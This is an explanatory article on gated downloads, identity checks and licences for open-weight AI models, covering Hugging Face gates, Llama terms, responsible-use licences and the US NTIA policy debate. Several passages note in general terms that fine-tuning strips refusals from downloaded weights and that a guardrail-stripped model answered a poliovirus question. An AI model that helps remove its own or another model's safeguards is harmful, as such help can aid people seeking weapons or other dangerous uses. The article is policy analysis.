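# Identity checks and gated downloads for open-weight AI models

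## How gated downloads work and what they check

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are in files that the public can download. Some developers let anyone download the files. Others use gated downloads, which require users to log in and meet a condition, such as accepting a licence or filling in a form. Some people who worry about misuse want developers to go further and verify each recipient's identity, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. People have disputed whether developers should do this, and whether governments should make them, since at least 2023, when the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked from a release meant for approved researchers.

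Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, with no connection to the developer, and train it further to change how it behaves. The files are large but manageable. The biggest Llama 3.1 model takes about 750 gigabytes of disk space, according to Meta's *Getting the models*. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with about twice as many weights running on two Apple desktop computers.

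A developer cannot recall a downloaded file or watch how it is used, because the copy sits on a machine the developer does not control. Meta tells Llama users in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what they type into a downloaded model or what comes out. The developer is left with legal remedies. Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model, but Meta has no technical means of finding out whether they did.

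### From free download to hosted use

The conditions that developers set vary a great deal in strength. The table runs from the loosest to the tightest.

| Condition | What the user does | What the developer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Free download | Takes the file | An internet address at most |
| Login and click | Signs in and accepts the terms | That an account with an email address accepted them |
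| Form | Types in a name, employer, country or purpose | What the user chose to write |
| Manual approval | Waits for a decision | Whether the answers look plausible, or match whatever the reviewer looks up |
| Documentary identity check | Shows a passport or a company record | That a real person or organisation is behind the request |
| Hosted use only | Sends requests to the developer's service | How the account uses the model, for as long as it uses it |

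Cloud companies also gate models with a login and a click. According to Amazon's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models*, users of Amazon's machine-learning platform who accept a model's licence can by default open the model and start fine-tuning it (training it further on new data).

Access controls up to and including manual approval can rely on what users say about themselves. A reviewer can make lying harder by looking up an employer or rejecting an odd request, but has little to go on when an applicant uses a real researcher's name. Checking identity documents makes this kind of impersonation much harder, but it doesn't show what the applicant plans to do with the model.

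Unlike a gated download, hosted use, also known as structured access, leaves the weights with the developer, who can refuse a single request or close an account months after opening it. Users have no copy to inspect, modify or run offline, so a model available only this way is not an open-weight model.

### Hugging Face's gate

Hugging Face runs the Hub, the main public website for sharing model weights, and most arguments about gating concern some version of its system. Models on the Hub are ungated by default. According to Hugging Face's guide *Gated models*, once a developer turns on access requests, anyone who wants the files must log in and request access in a browser. By clicking to agree, they share their username and email address with the developer.

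By default, approval is then automatic and the files are available immediately. In this mode, the gate records who got access but does not block anyone.

The developer can choose manual approval instead, which puts each request on a pending list until the developer accepts or rejects it. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, which covers gates over several models at once, adds that a rejected user cannot ask again. Developers can also automate manual approval by screening applicants on their own websites and having a script approve the usernames that pass. Hugging Face's examples are Meta's first release of Llama 2 and a developer who sells access and approves paying customers.

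Developers can also add fields to the form: a line of text, a tick box, a date, a list of countries or a menu of options. The sample form in the guide has a free-text field for a company name, a list of countries, a menu of intended uses (research, education or other) and a box the user ticks to promise to avoid commercial use. All of these answers are self-declared, and Hugging Face describes no step that compares them with a document or a register. They may still be useful, because some people will not make a false statement on a form, and a false statement can help a developer who later wants to show bad faith.

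Plans to vet organisations face a further limit because Hugging Face grants access only to individual users. A company with forty engineers appears as forty accounts, each with its own claim about where its owner works. One approval can also cover several models. According to Hugging Face, when an organisation gates a collection of models together, approving a user opens every model in it, including those added later. A developer who approves someone for a small model therefore also approves them for a stronger successor added to the same collection, unless someone reviews the list of approved users and removes them.

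After approval, a user who downloads through a script must supply a token, a kind of password tied to the account. The developer can export a report of all requests, with each user's account name, display name, email address and status, and the times of the request and any review. The report doesn't show what anyone did with the files, but the developer can use it to contact people about a flaw or to draw up a first list of accounts after an incident.

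The developer can withdraw access at any time without notice, even from users whom an automatic gate approved. Those users can no longer download files from that page, including corrected versions of the model, but they keep any files they have already downloaded. Hugging Face warns users that developers have "complete control over model access", but that control covers only the copy on the Hub.

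A developer whose licence rules out distribution in the European Union can add a line to the model's settings that blocks EU users. The setting works only if the model already has a gate. It relies on the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, rather than on what the user reports. A user can change where the connection appears to come from by using a virtual private network, a service that routes traffic through another country.

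### Llama

Meta's Llama models are the best-known example of gated downloads. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it handled access requests through its own website. According to Meta's *Llama 2*, the guide that came with the code, users had to accept the licence there, and Meta emailed them a download link once it approved their request. To download the model from Hugging Face instead, users had to apply to Meta first and then again on the Hub, where they got access within one or two days. Meta's *Access Llama 2 on Hugging Face* stated that the email addresses on the two accounts had to match. This requirement tied both accounts to one mailbox but did not show who owned it.

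The later version of the form, Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models*, has more fields. It requires a legal first and last name, a date of birth, an email address, a country, an organisation and a job title. Applicants must give the organisation's full name "with all corporate identifiers", and Meta warns that those who don't may not get access. Meta's gate on a test repository on Hugging Face has much the same fields, plus one that records the user's location from their IP address.

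Meta's guide *Hugging Face* says that reviewing a request made through that site can take up to a few days, but it gives no criteria. It is reasonable to guess that Meta screens applicants against sanctions lists, because the form collects the full legal names and birth dates needed to do so and the licence requires users to obey trade laws. Such a screen would catch a listed person who gave their real name, but the form has no place to upload a document. Someone who downloads directly from Meta gets a link that expires after 24 hours or five downloads, and can ask for a new one. Such links generally work for anyone who has them, so the time limit restricts casual sharing of the link but not sharing of the file.

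The licence restricts users more than the form does. By accepting it or using the model, a user agrees to a policy that forbids many uses, including violence, fraud, malware, weapons development and running critical infrastructure. Meta reviews the first recipient, but the licence lets that person pass the weights, with a copy of the licence, to people Meta has never reviewed.

A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Only that month counts, so a company that passes the threshold later is unaffected. Fortune (2023) noted that the clause fit oddly with Mark Zuckerberg's praise of open source on the day of the launch. The clause is hard to read as a safety measure because it singles out a handful of very large firms. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the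 same threshold.

The other group is individuals who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Meta grants them no rights to the Llama models that handle images as well as text, from Llama 3.2 onwards. The text of the Llama 4 policy in ScanCode LicenseDB exempts people who only use a product with the model inside. Meta also says that a company based outside the EU may have its European staff work with these models. Blocking EU IP addresses would enforce these rules poorly, because an IP address can indicate location but not legal status. A block would stop a licensed engineer in an American firm's Paris office and admit a French company's employee on a trip to New York.

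Meta called Llama 2 open source, and within days the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term, objected. Stefano Maffulli, then its director, wrote that the licence restricts commercial use for some users and forbids certain purposes to everyone. The definition allows neither, because it bars discrimination against persons, groups or fields of work. The *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, which the Korean operator SK Telecom wrote for companies that have to comply with such terms, likewise classes the licence as proprietary. In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI systems, which Llama also failed to meet. A Meta spokesperson replied that no single definition of open source AI exists and that the older ones do not capture the complexity of current models.

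That reply has some force against the 2024 definition, where people disagree about how much a developer must disclose about training data, but it doesn't address the 2023 objection, which concerns explicit restrictions on who may use the model and for what. When asked in its current FAQ whether Llama models are open source, Meta describes a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse, but does not say yes.

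Meta's practice in late 2026 is mixed. It still offers the Llama models under their old terms. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a home computer, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Muse Spark Open followed in October under a new Muse Model License with what Meta calls limited commercial terms. The announcement directs users to Hugging Face and three cloud platforms for the weights and doesn't mention an access request, though one may still be required. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and adapting models, offers a converted copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, under the same licence.

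Meta still reviews requests for SAM 3.1, a model that picks out objects in images. In *Access request review for SAM 3.1 gated repository*, the user chris16482 wrote that a request was still pending, a status that exists on the Hub only under manual approval. So Meta's gates are not simply stricter for more capable models.

### Responsible AI Licenses

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, lets people use, modify and share a model but forbids certain uses, as Meta's list does. BigScience, an international research project that Hugging Face coordinated, published one in May 2022 for its language model BLOOM. The forbidden uses included impersonating people, giving medical advice and generating information for law enforcement or asylum decisions. Licences of this type that also grant free access and reuse are called OpenRAIL. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under one in August 2022,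 which made the format widely known. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*, Daniel McDuff, Tim Korjakow, Scott Cambo and colleagues (2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences by the end of 2023.

Anyone who shares a copy or a modified version of the model must bind the next recipient to the same list of forbidden uses, and that recipient must do the same if they share it. The idea of passing on terms this way comes from "copyleft" software licences, which use it to keep software free.

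A developer can use a RAIL or a gate without the other. A gate controls who can download a model, while a RAIL governs how people use it afterwards and is meant to apply even to those who got the file from a friend without going through a gate. Many RAIL models have been free to download with no form to fill in. Conversely, the sample settings for the EU block in Hugging Face's guide put a gate on a model under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive licences.

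Critics object that the terms are vague, and Meta's experience with its own list supports the objection. Meta has had to publish explanations of "disinformation" and "critical infrastructure", and the explanations are broad. Disinformation covers false information that is intended to mislead people "(or does)", so an honest mistake could count. Critical infrastructure includes highways, bridges, tunnels and utilities, followed by "etc." Wording like this may lead a careful company to drop a harmless project, but it has no effect on a careless company that doesn't read the terms.

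Enforcement is even weaker. A developer must learn of the misuse, identify the person responsible, and then sue, possibly abroad and possibly over weights that copyright may not protect. Meta relies on reports sent to an email address to learn of misuse. The third complaint, again from the OSI, is that a licence that forbids fields of use is not open source, and that someone who combines several models must comply with several lists of banned uses at once.

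Defenders of RAILs accept much of this. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, by Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2022), argued that developers know the limits of their models and need a legal way to share them without consenting to every use. When Hugging Face presented OpenRAIL in 2022, it stressed the growth of norms, since a written list tells well-meaning users what the makers consider unsafe. The argument holds for firms with a legal department and a reputation to lose, because they read licences and can be taken to court. But a RAIL adds little protection beyond the criminal law against anonymous people who mean harm, since they have already decided to ignore that law.

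### A documentary check: OpenAI's organisation verification

None of the gates above verifies anyone's identity. For comparison, OpenAI introduced an identity check in April 2025 for organisations that build on its hosted models. To unlock some of its most advanced models and features, someone at the organisation had to present a government-issued identity document from a supported country. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI did not promise that every organisation would qualify. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

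Despite the name, the document belongs to a person. It shows that a real individual vouches for the account, which is more than a typed company name shows but less than a search of a company register would. The 90-day rule matters because it slows down anyone OpenAI has banned who tries to return under a new name.

OpenAI's passport check is useful in large part because OpenAI runs the model, so it can link a verified name to the account's requests and cut the account off. The same check on downloaded weights would give the developer a name and a date, but no record of how the model was used. OpenAI has not extended the check to its open weights. It released the gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and anyone could download them from Hugging Face without logging in.

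## The case for vetting who receives the weights

A developer who publishes weights gives them to everyone, including the few people who want help with malware or a pathogen, and cannot take them back after learning who those people are. Supporters of vetting conclude that developers should choose who receives the weights of the most dangerous models. Developers can then refuse people they have reason to distrust, and the people they accept have given their names and could lose their careers if they misuse the weights. This argument was originally made against releasing weights to anyone.

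### Hosting as the first choice

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the idea that a model's weights are both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on the weights, or run them on a suitable computer to write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can let people use it without giving them the weights. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

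OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of controlled access. Approved users reached the model through OpenAI's service, under rules that allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. OpenAI decided sensitive cases individually. Because it ran the model itself, it could enforce these rules, change them, or withdraw a capability that turned out to be harmful.

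A developer who releases a file has to settle all of this in advance, and Shevlane argued that any choice gives recipients either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. This stopped only people who didn't look for substitute code online.

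Most of this counts against vetted downloads too. Shevlane objected that when a developer sends software only to a select group, the recipients can pass it on and the developer cannot watch what they do with it. Expiring licence keys might let the developer withdraw access, but Shevlane expected them to be less secure than control over a hosted service. Encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key would also limit who can run them. Even so, Shevlane called structured access on users' own machines "an uphill struggle".

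A gate therefore gives the developer only one of the controls that hosting offers, the choice of who uses the model, and the developer can exercise it only before the download. Shevlane's reasoning supports a vetted download only where hosting is inadequate.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, often needs the weights. Shevlane hoped hosting could serve these researchers too. They would send their analysis tools to the developer, who would run them and return the results. This works for experiments the developer is willing to run, but it is less useful to a critic the developer would rather not help, or to a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines.

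Hosting also leaves the developer in charge of who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing weights does not share out power in the way people assume, because each user gains the freedom to use the model as they like but no say in how others use it. This is a fair point about open release, but it doesn't make a company's control over access any more democratic. Unless someone outside the company sets the rules, the company decides who counts as a legitimate researcher.

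### Downloads for a chosen group

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has been more willing to see some value in gating downloads. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted use, API access, download, and fully open, where the training data and other components are public too. Developers can separately choose whether to gate a hosted or downloadable model, but a fully open model is by definition ungated.

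Solaiman called gates on downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism" because researchers share things with people they know. They may lend a password, show a screen or send the file on. Solaiman still counted the gate as a guardrail because it makes sharing harder. A developer who takes this view should expect a gate to slow the spread of the weights but not stop it.

Solaiman and colleagues later looked at what people need, besides permission, to use a model. They estimated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model took at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before any other equipment. At that price, hardware probably kept out more people than Meta's form did. But some smaller models, including versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model, run on a personal computer. As strong models get cheaper to run, hardware keeps out fewer people, and the case for screening users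 in some other way gets stronger.

Solaiman and colleagues also listed drawbacks of checking users. Collecting personal data raises privacy concerns, and the data may be hard to verify. A developer who picks outside researchers by field may turn away someone whose contribution nobody foresaw.

Vetting can be temporary. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and checks for problems between them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes of the model over nine months, starting with the smallest. It later told the US government that it had done so because it was unsure whether people would use the model for purposes such as phishing emails. Shevlane objected that size is a crude control because the smaller versions were worse in general, not only at writing fake news.

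*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that depends on choosing people instead. A small group gets the model first, and the developer looks for unexpected uses and adjusts the safeguards before releasing it to everyone. This gives the developer time and information. But if the group downloads the weights, the developer learns only what members report, and people with a good record are unlikely to try what a criminal would. A leak can also end this stage early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

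NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed compulsory staged release as an option but advised against restricting weights for the time being. Some groups had asked the agency to go further, including the Center for AI Policy, whose *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the government to stop the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. That would still allow release to a few vetted recipients.

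### The tiers of *Beyond the Binary*

A more recent proposal would make vetted downloads a lasting arrangement for some models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued that developers should open a model only as far as they can show is safe. They described four levels of access.

| Model or purpose | Who gets the weights | Check on the user |
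|---|---|---|
| Models that pose little risk, which may be most of them | Anyone | None |
| Frontier models above a safety threshold that have clear scientific benefit | Credentialed researchers, through a verified-access programme | Credentials, with no set procedure |
| Broader, lower-risk experiments with restricted models | Nobody outside; users work in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the weights out of reach | None specified |
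| Models that are unsafe to release in any form | Nobody | Not applicable |

Only the programme for credentialed researchers makes vetting a condition of getting the weights. The word "credentialed" suggests a check on qualifications or employment, but Özcan and colleagues do not specify which documents an applicant must show, who would examine them, or what happens when a researcher changes jobs. They want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to develop the thresholds.

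Precedents for vetting recipients include dbGaP, a US archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, a store of health data for research. Both admit only approved researchers and hold them to security standards. Similar standards for model weights would go beyond Meta's gate on Llama, where the form has no question about how applicants will store the file. The comparison is limited because a genetic archive is useful mainly to specialists, while a strong general model has uses in almost every field. Reviewers would therefore face many more applicants with many more kinds of legitimate purpose.

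In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest more tentatively that some weights might in future go only to verified users for approved purposes in high-stakes fields. They say such a system would need "careful new design". Approving purposes is harder than verifying users, because a developer can read a research plan before the download but cannot check afterwards whether the researcher followed it.

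Biology has a precedent for checking purposes as well as people. Laboratories that make DNA to order have to screen what customers request, because some sequences could help build a weapon. Shevlane cited this as an example of structured access outside AI. The parallel fits hosted models better than gated downloads, because a laboratory can examine every sequence before making it, whereas a developer who has handed over the weights of a biological model sees none of the later requests.

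### Why safeguards inside the model are not enough

Casper and colleagues reviewed the research and found no method that makes a model reliably refuse dangerous requests no matter who holds it, which gives developers a reason to vet recipients. Users can switch off filters that run alongside a downloaded model, and further training can remove refusals trained into the weights. Independent testers have undone even the methods designed to resist such tampering, with modest resources. Defences that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

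Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In some areas this works better than training the model to refuse, since a model that was never trained on a branch of science is harder to turn into an expert in it. Results vary, though, and one team found a form of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so it is unclear how far filtering could make a model less useful for attack without also making it less useful for defense. A model that was never trained on a subject may also still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook.

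Vetting does not fix any of these weaknesses, but it reduces the number of people who can exploit them. It does not prevent accidents. Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards during ordinary fine-tuning without noticing, and a background check would not identify those users.

### Whether the law could reach the weights

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) disputes critics' claim that restrictions are futile once the weights are public. It responds to the reporter Tony Peng, who wrote that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate users. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replied that people would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers owned by companies such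 as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these firms. He argued that a ban would drive the model underground, and that ordinary companies and users would not want to seek it out there. Governments outlaw guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws, and MacCarthy sees no reason to treat AI differently.

People depend on those firms less than the reply claims, because they can copy files privately and run some strong models on their own desktops. But a restriction can be useful without stopping everyone. Someone who has to find an unofficial copy, judge whether it is genuine and buy the hardware to run it has more work to do than someone who clicks a link, and some people will give up. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, although existing copies remain in use.

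MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail safety assessments, not to vet the people who download them. Part of the argument also applies to compulsory gates, since a government could order the same hubs and cloud companies to check who is downloading a model. But a ban is easier to enforce, because it makes every copy on a public hub illegal. Under a vetting rule, some people hold the file lawfully, and any of them could leak it. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach companies and servers abroad, and looks to cooperation with China to close that gap.

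### Testing models and vetting people

Testing a model before release shows what it can do, regardless of who holds it. Vetting recipients is a separate policy, which a government could require with or without testing, and an identity check gives information only about the recipient.

The best-known statement in favor of testing in 2026 came out of a dispute over bans. In July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models, and US officials were reportedly considering restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition.

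In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he called for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

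Amodei does not propose vetting downloaders. One of Amodei's arguments against a ban is that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. By the same reasoning, a gate that admits every registered company would be useful mainly for turning away applicants who cannot show that they belong to one.

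Testing could show which models need a gate. Models that pass could be released to anyone. For those that fail, MacCarthy favours a ban, while Özcan and colleagues would let credentialed researchers download them if the scientific benefit were clear and the danger manageable. That compromise is hardest to defend in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help attackers weaponise a virus quickly, while organising a defence would take years. Even a single leak of such a model from a vetted group might be too dangerous, so it would be safer to give the same researchers access to a hosted version.

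Such tests also have to cover what a model can do after someone has tampered with it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable evaluations.

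## The case against compulsory gates

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The term covers large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. NTIA, which wrote the report, asked for public comments in February 2024 and received more than 300.

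Among the commenters who argued for openness, Hugging Face described gates as a useful tool that each developer may choose. Others opposed any rule that would limit who can get the weights, which would include a compulsory gate. The two positions are compatible. Meta, for example, put a gate on Llama and later signed a public letter against "premature restrictions" on open models.

### Gates as the developer's choice

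In its March 2024 comment, Hugging Face wrote that gated repositories can balance easy access for legitimate researchers with a limited release of the weights. It compared them with secure research environments, where researchers study the whole model inside an isolated virtual machine. These environments give the developer more control but need a lot of computing power and staff.

Hugging Face also distinguished the variety of people who have access to a model from their number. An independent organisation could run a gate and admit people from many fields who have well-justified projects, so that a varied group could examine the model without everyone having it. A platform can also add a gate later, if someone finds a new risk in a published model.

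When NTIA asked what hosting services should do about dangerous models, Hugging Face replied that its access tools let developers decide how to balance benefits and risks. The company enforces some limits itself, and had restricted GPT-4chan, a model prone to producing harassing text. But it did not ask for a law requiring developers to use gates.

The best argument for compulsory gates holds only if the rule covers nearly everyone who publishes strong models. The argument is that if developers can choose, careless ones won't use a gate, and a careful developer's gate achieves little when people can download an equally capable model without one.

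Any such rule also needs a definition of "widely available". Castro (2024) proposed one in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, a response to NTIA for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. The response borrows a test from the US tax authority, which counts a document as widely available if anyone can get an exact copy online without payment or special equipment. On this view, NTIA should count a gated model with automatic approval as widely available, which implies that such a gate restricts nobody.

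Castro did not say how to classify manual approval. If manual approval always excluded a model from the definition, a developer could escape the rule by reviewing each request and accepting almost all of them. Classifying models by whom the developer turns away would make more sense.

### How much risk a model adds

Many opponents of restrictions ask how much a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, ordinary software and other models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called the added risk "marginal risk" and proposed steps for assessing it. An analyst names a specific threat, then works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse and asks how easily the defences could adapt. Kapoor and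 colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to judge the marginal risk of open models.

Castro argued that it would be inconsistent to restrict a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb but not a search engine that can find similar instructions. Hugging Face added that hosted models can do as much harm as downloaded ones. It cited a fake recording of President Biden's voice, which led ElevenLabs, a hosted voice service, to ban an account.

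By the same reasoning, a gate cannot prevent more harm than the model would add. If a comparable model is available without a gate, the benefit is close to zero.

One good reply is that missing evidence does not show that the risk is small. *Policy Approaches*, the chapter of NTIA's report that weighs the options, cites a warning from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that no study had yet measured how much models trained on virology papers would help someone develop a biological weapon. Another is that if regulators compare each new model only with the last one, each increase in risk may look small even as the total becomes large. A third is that findings from early 2024 describe much weaker models than those of 2026.

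MacCarthy gives a more recent example. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused, but not whether its answer was correct or went beyond what a biology student could find in a library. Estimating what a gate would have prevented requires knowing both.

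### The lesson of encryption

Castro's main precedent is the American attempt to control strong encryption in the 1990s. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that encrypted messages much more strongly than the products US companies could legally export. The government investigated Zimmermann and eventually dropped the case. In Castro's account, policymakers came to see that the controls stopped American users and companies from protecting themselves but did not keep encryption from criminals.

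The encryption precedent is a good guide to what happens after release, because prosecuting the author does not bring back the copies. It is less useful for the period before release. Many skilled programmers could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but far fewer organisations can train a frontier model, and a government can set conditions while the developer still has the only copy. Encryption also mainly protects its user, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as much as a defender.

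Castro would rather governments target specific harms than the technology. When John Dillinger used getaway cars to rob banks, the government strengthened law enforcement instead of banning cars. But governments also license drivers and register vehicles, which is closer to a compulsory gate than to a ban, so the comparison is a stronger argument against a ban than against checks on users.

### Outside scrutiny and competition

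Open weights let people examine a model without the developer's permission. EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and studies open models, told NTIA that open weights let many more researchers work on safety than the few at company labs. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, cited researchers who used the weights of Mistral 7B to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. Hugging Face warned that a company can change a hosted model at any time, which makes outside experiments hard to repeat.

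These arguments are strong against a ban but weaker against a gate. Hugging Face cites a project that found a way to extract part of a commercial model through its public interface. The researchers developed the method on Llama 2, which Meta had gated. Evidently, researchers can still do a great deal of work when a gate accepts most people.

Strict gates are harder to defend, particularly if the developer decides who gets access. A company has little reason to give access to someone who wants to publish its model's flaws. Hugging Face suggested using an independent reviewer, which would remove that conflict of interest, but someone would have to pay the reviewer and set deadlines.

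The cost of checking users also affects competition. A large company can hire staff to inspect documents, while a group of volunteers probably can't. Castro noted that rules on sharing may be unworkable for open-source projects with no central developer. If a rule also covered modified versions, anyone who fine-tuned a model and posted the result would have to run a gate.

A government could reduce these costs by applying the rule only to the most capable models, whose developers can usually afford it. NTIA agreed that targeted restrictions may cost less than broad ones. But it is difficult to define which models the rule should cover. In *Recommendations*, the final chapter of its report, NTIA notes that the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests. A threshold based on size would soon have missed models as capable as those it was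 meant to cover.

Some people doubt that open weights are good for competition. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued that open weights discourage investment in new frontier models. The centre replied that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, a gate would help investment only if it kept paying customers from using cheaper open models, which is a commercial purpose and has little to do with misuse.

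### Free speech and anonymity

Several commenters told NTIA that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, noted that US courts have treated source code as expressive, and it suggested that a similar argument could cover weights. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, compared weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and said that people have a protected interest in publishing them.

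The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein disagreed in a 2024 Lawfare article, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. There is a strong case for his view, because programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas, but hardly anyone learns anything by reading billions of weights. Comparing weights to object code adds little support for a general right, because people use object code to communicate with machines. Even without a general right, the First Amendment could still protect distribution in particular cases, such as when a rule targets models for the opinions in their output.

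US law on compulsory gates remains unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. US courts generally expect a system that licenses speech to have clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Meta can run its gate without published criteria because it is a private company, but a government that ordered such gates would have more to justify. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

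Americans also have a right to receive speech without registering for it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. If weights count as speech, a rule that made Americans identify themselves before downloading a Chinese model would look rather similar to that law.

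Anonymity matters even where that law does not apply. Someone who opposes an authoritarian government may want a model to translate documents or draft leaflets. Hugging Face noted that hosted services may store what users type, while people who run a model themselves don't have to send their data to anyone. An identity check at the download would weaken that protection by putting the person's name on a list of people who have the model, though it would not reveal their questions.

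Governments could demand a list of people who downloaded a model, and thieves could steal it. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, describes a breach in Belgium that exposed the data of about 1.2 million people through a company serving municipal recycling centres. The breach did not involve AI downloads, but it illustrates how data collected for a routine purpose can reach criminals.

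A narrow rule would largely meet this objection, because a dissident can translate documents with an ordinary ungated model and does not need one that could help design a virus. Alternatively, an outside company could check the passport, tell the developer only that the applicant passed, and delete the record. This would protect the user, but nobody could then trace a misused copy to a name, so the gate would lose much of its deterrent effect.

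### What NTIA recommended

NTIA published its report in July 2024. It weighed three options.

| Option | Main arguments for | Main arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the weights of some models | Makes it harder for criminals and hostile states to adapt them | Slows research; may push investment abroad; does little if other countries do not follow; may breach the First Amendment |
| Monitor the risks and prepare to respond | Gives the government time to learn and allows narrower action later | Costs public money; burdens companies with reporting; leaves weights available in the meantime |
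| Accept or promote openness | Spares developers new rules; helps small businesses and universities | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce the risks |

NTIA put structured access and compulsory staged release under the first option, along with "licensing requirements for firms granted access to weights". Such licensing is close to a vetted download. But NTIA never discusses gated downloads specifically in the chapter, and it doesn't compare a gate that records an email address with one that requires a passport. Most of its objections concern measures that would keep the weights from the public altogether. NTIA said the harm to research would depend on the type and size of the restriction.

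In its recommendations, NTIA mentions that the government could order platforms to remove restricted weights or offer them only in "select instances", which might mean a gate. It did not explain who would choose the instances or what applicants would have to prove.

NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time, and not enough evidence to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act when the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet do this for many of the risks.

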